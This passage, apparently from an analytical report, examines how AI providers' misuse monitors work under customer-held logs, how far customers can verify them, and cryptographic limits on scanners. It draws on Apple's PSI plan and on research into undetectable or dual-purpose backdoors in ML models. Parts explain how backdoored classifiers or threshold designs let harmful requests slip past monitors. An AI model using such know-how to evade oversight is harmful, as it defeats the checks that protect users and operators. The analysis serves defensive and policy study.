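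The publishers say they took two years to learn what OpenAI could search, even with experienced lawyers, a judge and the power to demand documents. If their allegations about the logs are right, detection would probably be even harder for an ordinary customer, who has none of these.

### Deleted data and data never stored

A provider that promises to delete text still holds it until the deletion date. Before then, a court order or a change of policy can prevent the deletion, or a burglar can steal the text. A shorter retention period reduces the exposure, from about 300,000 of the bank's requests under a 30-day rule to about 10,000 under a one-day rule. But the provider always holds some data, and an order like Wang's can halt the deletion of all of it at once.

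If a provider never stored a conversation, nobody can later obtain it from the provider, however strong their legal grounds. Zero data retention (ZDR) is therefore worth more to a bank than a short retention period, even though both are promises. It protects the bank against anyone who later seeks the data, including the provider's own future management, but not against a provider that falsely says it stores nothing.

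It also does not settle what a court may order for the future. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), TorrentSpy, a website for finding files to download, argued that it had no logs of its users' requests because the data passed only briefly through its servers' working memory. A federal court in California held that such data counted as stored information and ordered the site to start keeping it. Wang's order did not go that far, and a bank's confidential traffic is a less obvious target than the records of a site accused of mass piracy. Still, even under a ZDR contract, a provider that can read a request while processing it is technically able to record it, and a judge may be able to order it to do so.

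## Logs held by the customer: Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 monitoring systems

A provider that keeps no logs, and so has none to hand over, cannot search past activity for attacks that unfold over days. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each designed a system to avoid this problem by having the customer hold the log. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on August 19. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1 and opened a public beta to eligible customers on November 23. Both systems allow the provider's software, but not its employees, to read the stored text.

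Both companies want a log so that they can catch attacks spread over many requests, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its 30-day rule. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that a system cannot detect behavior across time unless it retains something across time. Under these systems, "zero data retention" means that the customer keeps the text and the provider keeps none.

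### One request under Anthropic's system

Suppose an employee of the bank asks Claude to look for weaknesses in the bank's payment software. Anthropic's real-time classifiers scan the exchange, and Claude replies. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) says that Anthropic then transfers the prompt and the reply to storage that the bank supplies, and promptly deletes its own temporary copies.

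That storage is an account the bank rents from a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. The bank sets the access policies, keeps the audit logs and holds the encryption keys. Anthropic's *API and data retention* calls the contents "Sealed Safety Data". Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), drawing on Anthropic's product documentation, reports that the records can include prompts, replies and the model's reasoning, in a protected format that even the customer's own staff cannot read directly. The bank therefore needs its own copy of a conversation, or some further tool, to see what the scanner examined. Anthropic may want to keep the reasoning from customers who could train a rival model on it.

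The log covers 30 days. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, says in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic software, run by the cloud service, makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. Anthropic's September announcement describes the scans as covering a rolling window of traffic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* objected that the company had not stated the window's length, which matters for estimating what an attacker could hide by spacing requests out. The window cannot be longer than 30 days, since the scanner cannot read data the customer no longer has.

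The scans look for stolen credentials, cyber or biological misuse, and AI agents that go beyond what their users intended. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* gives the example of an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database. Scanning for such agents directly benefits the bank, which would be the victim.

If a scan finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a record called a Safety Case. The record lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or replies. The bank's security team can retrieve it from storage or through an API and feed it into the software that gathers the bank's other security alerts. The team then reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Abdullahi says it has seven calendar days to do so.

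Turow told Bloomberg in November that Anthropic also receives an alert, but without access to the related data. Abdullahi describes what the company receives as monitoring metadata. The September announcement described flags as going directly to the customer and did not mention a copy for Anthropic.

In the example, the search for weaknesses might well produce a case in a cyber category. The bank's reviewer can look up whether the employee belongs to the team that tests the bank's defenses and, if so, clear the case in minutes. Even with the full transcript, an Anthropic reviewer would find this much harder, because that information is in the bank's staff directory, not the conversation. The announcement does not explain what happens if the bank calls a case harmless and Anthropic, which sees only the metadata, disagrees.

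Under this arrangement, a litigant in a dispute like the New York Times case who wanted the bank's conversations would find little at Anthropic. The litigant would have to seek them from the bank instead, which could defend its own confidentiality in court.

EFS does not cover uploaded files or the containers in which Claude runs code. Anthropic refuses new batch jobs from customers on EFS and does not run its hosted agents for them, but it warns customers not to rely on the API to block every excluded feature. If a developer at the bank uses an excluded feature that the API does not block, Anthropic keeps the data under that feature's ordinary policy.

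A more serious uncertainty is whether Anthropic may keep flagged text under EFS. Anthropic reserves the right to keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a session, even for customers with "ZDR or HIPAA arrangements" (HIPAA is the US health-privacy law). EFS is supposed to leave Anthropic with no flagged text to keep, but the same page calls the new arrangement "EFS ZDR" and does not specify whether the two-year clause applies to it. A bank would want its contract to specify whether the clause applies.

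### The same request under OpenAI's system

Under PSP, the bank's text is again stored on infrastructure that the bank controls. According to its API documentation, OpenAI requires customers that want both zero data retention and PSP to set up their own storage. OpenAI's automated systems then examine related interactions together. The August preview does not include a schedule for these scans or the length of the period they cover.

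If the systems identify a risk, the bank receives the full alert. OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. Its personnel do not receive the text even after a flag. The legal exception for images that may show child sexual abuse still applies.

OpenAI has outlined how an appeal would work. The bank investigates using the information in its own systems and may choose to share relevant material with OpenAI to contest a decision or explain legitimate activity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company had given few details, including about how it will handle false positives.

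A customer can be under pressure to share its logs. If OpenAI suspended the bank's account over the search for weaknesses in the bank's payment software, the most persuasive defense would be the conversation itself, which lists those weaknesses. The bank would have to choose between disclosing them and risking the loss of the model. A letter confirming that the employee runs authorized tests might be enough, but OpenAI would then have to trust the bank without seeing the conversation.

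### When another company holds the text or runs the scan

Both systems come in more than one form, and the party that the bank must trust changes with the form.

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who holds the key | Who runs the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFS on Anthropic's own platform | The bank's cloud account | The bank | Anthropic or the cloud company (accounts differ) |
| EFS on Amazon Bedrock, or on Google Cloud where Google manages the service | The bank's cloud account | The bank | Amazon or Google |
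| ZDR with PSP | Storage the bank controls | Not specified in the preview | OpenAI's automated systems |
| PSP with storage at OpenAI | OpenAI's servers | The bank, according to the preview | OpenAI's automated systems |

Metz reports, without distinguishing between deployments, that the cloud service runs Anthropic's scanning software. Help Net Security says this only of Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service, where the entire data flow stays inside the cloud company's environment. This may reassure a bank that already keeps its records with Amazon, because no new company gains access, but it doesn't help the bank see what the scanner looks for.

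The version that stores logs at OpenAI is harder to assess. In August OpenAI wrote that customers would control the keys and that its personnel would have no copy. The API documentation now lists Private Retention with PSP, formerly "Eyes Off", the encrypted log to which OpenAI may move customers after written notice. OpenAI can use it to retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. The description does not mention customer-held keys, and it excludes human review "unless required by applicable law". If only the customer had the key, OpenAI could not open the log for a court and would hardly need that exception. Either Private Retention is a different product from the one in the preview, or the published terms are looser than the preview suggested.

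### Whether the bank can check the scanner

Neither company's announcement or API documentation describes any way for a customer to inspect the scanning software, confirm which version is running, or read a complete list of what it looks for. Going by these documents, the bank must accept the provider's description. OpenAI's documentation refers customers to a technical white paper and a set-up guide for further details of PSP.

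The descriptions also leave the scope of the search unclear. In its announcement, Anthropic promises a search for "signals of serious misuse, including" the cyber, biological and credential categories, so these categories are only examples. OpenAI describes its signal as "narrowly defined" but does not publish the definitions in the preview. A bank could not use either text to show that a scan for sanctions evasion, for example, was prohibited.

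Large customers helped shape EFS. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, the banking security body that worked with Anthropic, set out their questions. Its chief executive, Scott DePasquale, quoted by Help Net Security, said they needed to know who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can and cannot see, and when a human may look. His list covers access, but not who decides what the review looks for in the text or how a bank would learn of a change. Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, described the resulting division of work with approval: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

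Storing the text with the customer changes who can copy it, lose it or surrender it to a court. It does not by itself limit what the provider can search for, because the provider still supplies the query and can change it as easily as before.

The companies also don't explain how their software can read text that they cannot. A scanner needs the text in readable form while it works. If it runs on an ordinary server, the server's administrators could normally look into its memory, so the companies would be relying on internal access rules to keep employees out. A secure enclave with attestation could let the bank check part of this, but neither announcement mentions one. OpenAI is separately testing private inference, which Metz says hides prompts from the company even while its technology processes them.

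### What a customer-held key proves

Customer-held keys are the most cryptographic part of these arrangements, and both companies already offered them for data on their own servers. The usual method has two layers, which OpenAI outlines in its overview of Enterprise Key Management:

1. The provider generates a data key and encrypts the customer's text with it.
2. A master key, held in the customer's account with a cloud company, encrypts the data key.
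3. The provider keeps only the encrypted data key alongside the text.
4. To read the text, the provider's software must ask the cloud company's key service to unlock the data key, and the service records the request.

The customer can therefore cut off access without the provider's cooperation. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour of a customer disabling its key. If the customer deletes the key, nobody can recover the text. This protects the customer much better than waiting for a provider to confirm deletion, as long as the provider has made no other copy.

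A customer's key protects only text written after it takes effect, and once a customer has attached a key to Anthropic's service, the customer cannot remove or replace it. The key does not protect text while Claude is answering a request, because the model has to process readable text, which the provider's real-time classifiers can also examine at that point.

According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, the company can also re-encrypt specific content outside the customer's key so that an investigation can continue without that key. It does this in rare cases, such as a confirmed finding of severely harmful content. Disabling the key would not block access to the re-encrypted copy. The customer receives a record of each re-encryption.

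The key service's log is an imprecise record of what has been read. Anthropic tells customers that their cloud provider's audit logs record every operation Anthropic performs with their key. However, Anthropic's software keeps unlocked keys in memory for short periods, so reading a conversation may not create a new entry. If one data key covered a whole day of the bank's traffic, a single entry could mean that the software had opened one request or all 10,000.

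### What an access log proves

Anthropic offers a second record, Access Transparency, which shows when its employees view a customer's text. Each entry gives the message number, the employee's department, and a reason from a published list, such as a safety review, but not the employee's name. Entries reach the customer within two business days. The bank could match the message number to its own records and learn that someone in the safeguards department read a particular memo on Tuesday.

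In a beta feature, Anthropic also writes each entry to a signed, append-only log for that customer. The customer can check on its own machines that an entry is in the log and that each new version of the log extends the old one without altering it. With these checks, the customer could detect it if Anthropic deleted an entry the customer had already seen.

These checks apply only to views that were logged. Anthropic's internal tools are set up to log each view. If an engineer found a way around them, the log would still be consistent, but the view would be missing from it. The mathematics protects entries from later tampering, while the bank still relies on Anthropic to log every view.

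Access Transparency also leaves out automated processing by design. Anthropic warns that an empty feed means only that no employee has viewed the content, and that automated systems may still have processed it. Under EFS with human review switched off, the feed should stay empty, so any entry for a human view would be a sign that something had gone wrong. The scanner, which does nearly all of the reading, would not appear in the feed. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed service do not get the feed and must use the cloud company's own controls.

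The bank can learn more about the scanner from its own storage account. Cloud storage services can record which file was read, when, and under which identity. If the bank turned on this logging, it could see the scanner's reads during its 15-minute window and notice any by an unfamiliar identity or at an unexpected hour. The cloud company creates these records, so Anthropic would have difficulty falsifying them.

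The bank cannot tell from the log what a program was checking for. Suppose the agreed scanner opens 300,000 stored requests to check whether they show an attack, and a second program opens the same requests to find out which employees are looking for another job. Both visits would leave identical log entries. One program could also run both checks in a single visit, since software that has read a text once can analyze it for any number of purposes.

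### Whether a narrow signal is enough

The providers answer that they do not need to see the text, so customers need not worry much about what happens to it. Axios reports that OpenAI says it needs some context over time to detect risks, but can get it without holding the content. OpenAI bases enforcement on the kind of activity in the alert, as it already does with its systems for single requests. Anthropic still sees value in having a person confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but many customers told it that this person must be on their own staff. Rules restrict who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and the customers' staff already have the training and clearance.

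A narrow signal reduces what a curious or dishonest provider could learn. If each alert to the provider can name one of eight categories and one of four levels of severity, there are 32 possible combinations, or five bits of information. Twenty alerts a day would carry 100 bits, plus any information revealed by their timing. By comparison, if the bank's 10,000 daily requests average 3,000 characters each, their text comes to about 240 million bits. The alerts could not carry the text of the memo, but a scanner could still be designed to leak a fact about the bank, for example by reporting "cyber, low severity" whenever the bank seemed to be preparing a takeover bid.

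The bank can also partly check for such abuse. It receives its own alert, so it can open the flagged conversation and see whether it is related to hacking. Repeated cyber alerts on merger memos would be suspicious. This check works only if the bank and the provider receive alerts about the same events, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has described a way to confirm that. Their announcements also do not mention a cap on the number of alerts.

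Gogia accepts the basic design. He told CBINEWS that security teams have worked with derived indicators for a generation, and that the difficulty is verification, not feasibility. He was referring to incident investigations, where a short label is weak evidence. OpenAI may know that an account triggered a severe cyber alert but be unable to tell whether the activity was an intrusion or an authorized test. The customer has the text but may not know why a pattern of requests triggered the alert.

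In August he described the two companies as disagreeing over how much raw content should accompany the signal. Anthropic wanted enough to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the provider to hold the alert and leave the case material with the customer. Three months later Anthropic was offering eligible customers an arrangement much like the one OpenAI had wanted. Those customers still had to keep 30 days of text, but Anthropic no longer required that its own staff be able to read it.

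That concession is safest when the customer is honest. If thieves have stolen the bank's access key, the bank's security team is the right recipient of the alert. If the customer is a front for a hacking group, the full alert goes to the attackers and shows them which of their conversations triggered it. The provider receives only a category and a severity, so it can close the account but cannot study the attack to improve its classifiers. Limiting the system to eligible customers reduces this risk, since a front company would have more trouble passing as an established bank.

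Separate storage may also make it harder to detect an attack spread across several customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite coordination between accounts as a reason for monitoring over time. A scanner inside one bank's storage can compare that bank's accounts, but matching them against another company's traffic would require some information about the text to leave both customers' storage. Category labels alone would rarely show that two intrusions came from the same attacker.

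The customer's staff also have to investigate the alerts. Gogia said that zero data retention relocates the forensic burden without removing it, and Help Net Security told security chiefs at regulated firms that they now had to staff the alert queue. If the bank's 10,000 requests made up 1,000 conversations a day and the scanner wrongly flagged one in 1,000, the bank would get about 30 false cases a month. At two hours each, these would take 60 hours. A team that used the full seven days for each case would have about seven open at any time. A large bank already has people for this, but a small firm that chose zero retention because it could not risk a leak may have nobody who can tell whether a flagged conversation was an attack.

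## Cryptographic limits on a scanner: Apple's 2021 photo-matching plan

Storing the log with the customer still lets the provider decide what its scanner looks for. In August 2021 Apple proposed a much more restricted scanner, meant to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple's cryptographers designed it to match photos against one fixed list and reveal nothing about photos that didn't match. It is still the fullest public attempt to use cryptography to limit what a monitor can do, though Apple never launched it. The mathematics was sound, but users had no way to find out what was on the list.

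### From a photo to a sealed voucher

An ordinary hash function can't match altered copies of a photo, because cropping an image or saving it at lower quality gives it an unrelated hash. A perceptual hash function gives similar images the same hash. Apple's version, NeuralHash, runs each photo through a neural network that describes its appearance as a long list of numbers. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) explains that Apple then reduces each number to a single bit. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) Small edits change the numbers slightly but seldom flip a bit, so the hash usually stays the same.

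Apple's plan used private set intersection (PSI), which lets two parties who each hold a list find the entries they share without disclosing the others. In Apple's version, only the server learns the result. If the phone instead sent its fingerprints to Apple, Apple would have a record of every photo. If Apple sent the list to the phone, offenders could use it to check which of their images were safe to upload.

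Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021), in *The Apple PSI System*, build the protocol from points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add two such points or multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the product to the number. In simplified form, the protocol has five steps:

1. Apple picks a secret number *α*. It converts each listed fingerprint *x* into a point H(*x*) and puts *α*H(*x*) in a table that comes with the phone's operating system. It also publishes *L* = *αG*, where *G* is a standard point that everyone knows.
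2. When the user uploads a photo with fingerprint *y*, the phone goes to the place in the table where *y* would be if it were listed. It finds some point *P* there, since Apple fills the empty places with random points.
3. The phone picks two random numbers, *β* and *γ*, and computes *Q* = *β*H(*y*) + *γG* and *S* = *βP* + *γL*.
4. It turns *S* into a key, encrypts some information about the photo with it, and uploads the result with *Q*. Apple calls this package a safety voucher.
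5. The server multiplies *Q* by its secret number *α*.

If the photo is on the list, then *P* = *α*H(*y*), and the server's result is

$$\alpha Q = \beta\alpha H(y) + \gamma\alpha G = \beta P + \gamma L = S.$$

The server now has the key and can open the voucher. If the photo is not on the list, *S* looks like a random point to the server, and the server cannot open the voucher. The phone cannot distinguish the two cases because it does not have *α*.

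### A key in thirty pieces

A single match could be a mistake, so Apple added a second protection, which its *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* describes as threshold secret sharing. Each voucher contains a low-resolution copy of the photo, encrypted under a key tied to the user's account. The phone splits that key into shares and puts one in each voucher. Apple planned to require about 30 shares to reconstruct the key. Decentralized Thoughts' *The private set intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (2021) identifies this threshold as the interesting part of the construction.

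The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. Suppose that three shares should be enough and that the key is the number 5. All the arithmetic is modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 13. The phone picks two random numbers, say 4 and 2, and forms

$$f(x) = 5 + 4x + 2x^2 \pmod{13}.$$

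The shares are *f*(1) = 11, *f*(2) = 8 and *f*(3) = 9, and the key is *f*(0). For every quadratic, *f*(0) = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3). Anyone with all three shares can therefore compute 33 − 24 + 9 = 18 and take the remainder after dividing by 13 to get the key, 5.

Someone with only the first two shares can work out only that the key is 9 + *f*(3). The missing share could be any number from 0 to 12, and each gives a different key. All 13 keys remain equally likely, so no amount of computing power would help. A photo that isn't on the list contributes nothing, because the server cannot open the voucher that contains its share.

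The server could still count the vouchers whose outer layer opened, which would reveal how many matches someone had. To prevent this, the phone occasionally sends a dummy voucher that looks like a match but contains no usable share. Below the threshold, the server cannot distinguish real matches from dummies.

Apple (2021) tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not abuse images and found three false matches. It then assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and set a threshold of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, even an account with a million photos would produce only one false match on average, so reaching 30 by chance would be extremely unlikely. But the calculation works only if errors are independent. Thirty nearly identical photos of one scene could all produce false matches, and someone could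 also create false matches deliberately.

### What the proofs covered

Critics hardly disputed the plan's two mathematical guarantees: Apple could not read any voucher from an account below the threshold, and it never learned anything about the content of unlisted photos.

The rest of the system weakened the first promise slightly. Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk, in *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, examined the plan together with iCloud's method of storing photos and found that the combination could reveal the identities of users with fewer matches than the threshold. To save space, Apple derives a photo's encryption key from the photo itself, so identical photos produce identical encrypted files and the server keeps only one copy. Once Apple had confirmed an image in one account, for example, it could look for other accounts that stored the same encrypted file. The leak came from combining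 the matching protocol, which had no flaw of its own, with a storage system that the protocol's security proof did not cover.

The proofs did not establish that the list contained only abuse images. Bhowmick and colleagues define the user's privacy relative to the list *X* that the server supplies, requiring that the server learn nothing beyond the protocol's output for that *X*. The theorem would also hold if *X* consisted of photos of a protest. Pinkas wrote in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection* that the system could reveal no information about "non-CSAM content", but this is true only if the list is what Apple said it was. Canetti and colleagues likewise note that a system that reveals only abuse images to Apple's staff is very different from one that reveals only images that somebody at a child-safety organization has designated as abuse.

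The list plays the same role in this scanner as the query does in a text classifier, and users cannot see it for much the same reason that the bank cannot see its provider's query. Here, though, secrecy was a design requirement, and Bhowmick and colleagues specify that even a dishonest user must learn nothing about the list except its size. The same cryptography prevents offenders from testing images against the list and honest users from checking whether it includes political photos.

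Apple could not check the list either. In the United States, the only non-governmental organization that may legally hold child sexual abuse images is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which would give Apple the fingerprints but not the images. Apple acknowledged that it could not inspect this process, and it assumed in its threat model that other images might get onto the list through error or coercion.

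### Two governments, a published hash and a reviewer

To deal with that risk, Apple proposed several safeguards outside the cryptography. A fingerprint would go on the list only if at least two child-safety organizations under different governments had independently submitted it, so a single government could not add a photo by pressuring one organization.

Apple would also publish a hash of the encrypted list with each version of its operating system, and each phone would display the hash of its own copy. A match would show the user that the phone had the official list and not a special one for dissidents, provided the phone displayed the true hash. Apple said researchers could check this by inspecting its code. An auditor could also confirm, on Apple's premises, that the list contained only entries common to the organizations' submissions. None of these checks would show what the original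 images depicted. Canetti and colleagues add that Apple never specified the details of the audit.

Finally, a person at Apple would examine the low-resolution copies before the company reported anyone. If protest photos were on the list, the reviewer would see a protest and file no report, so a government would have to corrupt the reviewers as well as the list to get one. But by the time the reviewer decided, the server would already have identified an account with dozens of listed protest photos, and Apple's staff would have looked at them. A government that could make Apple hand over the account's name would therefore not need a report.

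### The critics and Apple's retreat

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) gave the fullest case against the plan. Fourteen computer scientists and security specialists wrote it, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of public-key cryptography. They objected to all client-side scanning, which is any scanning on the user's own device, and used Apple's plan as their main example.

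They argued that only policy kept the scanner within its limits. Once the system was on a billion devices, Apple could make a small change to add new kinds of images, lower the threshold of 30, or scan photos that the user never uploaded. The two-government rule depended on Apple's willingness to keep enforcing it, and they asked what Apple would do if governments colluded, for example if Russia and Belarus submitted the same list. They also pointed out that Apple had given way to governments before, when it moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to centers under a state-owned company's control and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

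A scanner had served a second purpose before. In 2009 China required a program called Green Dam on all new PCs. The authorities presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them.

Abelson and colleagues also objected that the public cannot examine what the scanner targets, a problem with almost any hidden list. The law forbids publishing abuse images, and a published detector might help offenders evade it or recover some of the material. They concluded that this kind of secrecy is incompatible with accountability. They also reported that within 48 hours of NeuralHash's code being published, anonymous programmers had made innocent images with the same fingerprints as other pictures. Apple had planned for such matches with a second, secret hash on its servers and with human review.

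Apple had already answered some of these points in its threat model. It promised to refuse any request to add other images. It also stressed that the scanner could act only on photos being uploaded to iCloud, and that every user received the same software, which outside researchers could inspect. The inspection argument is somewhat persuasive, because a change to the software or the list would leave evidence on the phones. The promise to refuse requests was at best a contractual assurance, which a government can override.

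Apple's users would still have been able to check more than customers of the many services that already scanned on their own servers. Abelson and colleagues concede that the public can see little of how those services' scanners are trained, and they praise Apple for publishing its design. But they object that a scanner on a phone can reach everything stored there, including things its owner never meant to share. This is a good reason to treat phones differently, but it applies less to a bank that already sends its text to an AI provider. For the bank, a scanner with a fixed list and a public hash would be an improvement.

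Apple postponed the launch in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped the plan. In August 2023, it told the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that wanted it to scan, that it had done so because scanning for one type of content opens the door to bulk surveillance, as critics had argued. Scheffler and Mayer (2023) note in a survey of content moderation under encryption that the academics who had designed a similar protocol also had doubts about using it.

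### Verifying a list that nobody may read

Some of the gap can be closed without publishing the list. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed protocols for three kinds of public check:

- **Approval.** Outside groups certify the list, and anyone can verify that they did so.
- **Absence.** The operator proves that a particular lawful image is not on the list.
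- **Notification.** A user eventually learns of a false match.

Apple could use the arithmetic of its own system to prove that a particular photo is not on the list. Suppose a human rights group asks about a famous photo of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests with fingerprint *y*. Apple could publish *α*H(*y*), the value that the photo would have in the table, along with a mathematical proof that it had used the same secret *α* as for the rest of the list. Anyone could then check that the value was missing from the table without learning anything about the entries in it.

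These proofs would constrain a government that wanted to find people with a well-known photo. However, each proof covers one fingerprint, so somebody has to think of the right picture to check. Proofs for a thousand photos of a protest would not show whether the list contained another photo of the same protest. A security service may most want to trace an image of a leaked document that no outsider knows exists.

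The people who certify the list must be able to judge the images, and the law allows very few organizations to hold them, so the groups best placed to approve the list may be the ones that compiled it. Adding independent groups would help, but users would then have to trust those groups, which is the recursive oversight problem again. Notification works only after the event, but it would give a user evidence of a wrong match, whereas the bank has no such evidence when its provider runs an extra query.

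Scheffler and colleagues describe the protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing matching systems, but they accept that technology alone cannot fully settle whether the list, or the software that uses it, deserves trust. The larger burden is probably institutional, because someone has to recruit certifiers, give them legal protection and decide which proofs of absence to demand.

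### A fingerprinting model with a second purpose

Even if the list were perfect, the neural network that makes the fingerprints would remain a concern. Apple assured users that this network, NeuralHash, contained no information about abuse images, could not detect features such as faces, and could only determine whether two pictures were really the same picture.

Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, showed that a single network can be trained both to give copies of an image the same fingerprint, as any photo-matching system must, and to recognize the face of one chosen person. Their network was not a general face detector or recognizer, so a tester looking for those abilities would not find them.

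To activate the second purpose, the operator adds one image to the list. The image looks illegal, so a person checking the list would not notice anything unusual. The scanner then responds to photos of the target as if they were copies of that image. Jain and colleagues warn that such a system could turn billions of devices into tools for locating individuals.

Nobody has shown that NeuralHash contained anything of the kind. Apple's other safeguards would also have made it harder to exploit, because two organizations would have had to submit the image and about 30 photos of the target would have had to match. Still, the result defeats most checks on the list itself. The published hash would be correct, the certifiers would approve the list, and a proof that it contained no photo of the target would be valid.

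### Backdoors that no test can find

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that even a more careful inspection of a network can miss a backdoor. In their scenario, a customer hires a contractor to train a classifier. The contractor keeps a secret key and can use it to slightly change any input so that the classifier gives whatever answer the contractor wants. To anyone without the key, the classifier appears normal.

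They prove two main results, which differ in how much the inspector can see:

| | Inspector can only run the model | Inspector also has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Certain simple models, including one trained with a method called random Fourier features |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | A noisy-equation problem from lattice cryptography is hard |
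| Result | No feasible set of tests finds an input on which the altered and original models differ | No feasible analysis distinguishes the altered model from an honest one |

Nearly all cryptographers accept the assumption about signatures, since much of the internet's security depends on it. The assumption about lattices is also widely accepted. The result for a fully visible model, however, covers much simpler models than the large networks that now scan text. It rules out a general test that would certify any model as clean, but it does not prove that every backdoor in a large network is undetectable, and inspectors do find crude ones.

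*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two co-authors, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, and the model is right on nearly all inputs. To evaluate it at *x*, the user picks a random *r*, queries the model at *x* + *r* and at *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. This avoids triggering the backdoor, which needs a carefully prepared input, because the model receives only random ones. The method works when the correct answers have a simple mathematical structure like this, but nobody knows of one for deciding whether a text seeks help with a cyberattack.

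Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended undetectable backdoors to deep networks whose weights the inspector can see. They assume that the developer first obfuscates the network, rewriting it so that it works as before but reveals nothing about how it does so. An inspector could reasonably refuse to approve an obfuscated model.

The theorem's backdoor responds to inputs that someone has prepared with the key. An attacker who had the key could use it to get malicious requests past the scanner. The bank worries most about the provider spying on it, but this backdoor would not help with that, because the bank's staff would not prepare their merger memos with the key. The provider would need a model that reacted to ordinary memos, which is closer to what Jain and colleagues built. The bank has a better chance of catching such a model, because it can run its own memos through it and look for strange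 results. But it has to guess the right subject, just as a tester of the fingerprinting model would have to guess whose face to try.

### When the monitor is a learned model

Part of the bank's scan could work as Apple's did, because searching traffic for stolen passwords or access keys means comparing strings with a list. Private set intersection could hide the bank's other text from the provider and the provider's list from the bank. Checking the list would also be easier than it was for Apple, because an outside auditor may lawfully read a list of stolen keys.

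The search for cyber or biological misuse has no such list. Whether a text matches depends on the written query and the model's millions or billions of weights, and even with a full copy of both, the bank would not know every text that the model would flag. The operator could prove that one memo gets a low score, much as Apple could have proved that one photo was absent from the list, but the next memo might get a high score.

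The bank can get firmer assurance about how the model was made. If the provider commits to its training data and draws its random numbers from a public source, an auditor can in principle repeat the training and compare the results. This would expose a trainer who had tampered with the random numbers, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' result for visible models. It would not expose a second purpose built into the data. Somebody would still have to examine the data, and a large model's training data is too much for anyone to read.

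Apple's threshold is also hard to transfer to a text scanner, because it relied on false matches being so rare that 30 matches were very unlikely to all be false. If a text scanner wrongly flags 1% of the bank's 10,000 daily requests, an innocent bank reaches 30 flags in a little over seven hours. False flags would average 100 a day and typically vary by about 10, so they would rarely reach a threshold of 150 a day. But an attacker with the bank's stolen key could send about 40 harmful requests every day without unlocking anything, and even a single answer about a biological weapon may be too many.

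## Computing on data nobody sees: an encrypted chatbot and zero-knowledge audits

Apple's protocol could only compare a hidden photo's fingerprint with a list, but a scanner for cyber misuse has to run a whole model over a whole text. Cryptography can hide the text during such a run, and in 2026 it began to work on real language models, though slowly. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server run a model on text it cannot read. Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove a fact about its model or data without revealing them. Neither method needs sealed hardware.

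### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Suppose the bank's secret key is the number 10,007. To encrypt a digit, the bank adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of the key:

- 3 becomes 3 + 20 + 47 × 10,007 = 470,352.
- 4 becomes 4 + 50 + 82 × 10,007 = 820,628.

The server adds the two encrypted numbers and returns 1,290,980. The bank divides this by the key and gets a remainder of 77, whose last digit, 7, is the answer. The server has added 3 and 4 without knowing either number or the result.

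The first multiplication also works. The product leaves a remainder of 23 × 54 = 1,242, which ends in 2, as does 3 × 4 = 12. But the random multiples of 10, known as noise, have grown. If the server multiplies by the encrypted 4 again, 1,242 × 54 = 67,068 is larger than the key, so the division leaves a remainder of 7,026 and the bank reads 6 instead of 8.

Real schemes use far larger numbers and different mathematics, but noise limits them in the same way. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry showed how to get past the limit with a step called bootstrapping. The server uses an encrypted copy of the key to run the decryption procedure on a noisy number. Everything stays encrypted throughout, and the server gets the same value with less noise.

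A language model mostly adds and multiplies, and polynomials can approximate the remaining steps. Bootstrapping takes up much of the computation. *Cerium* (2025), which presents software for encrypted computing on several processors, counts 5,890 bootstraps when the model Llama 3 8B processes a prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words).

### Bel-0

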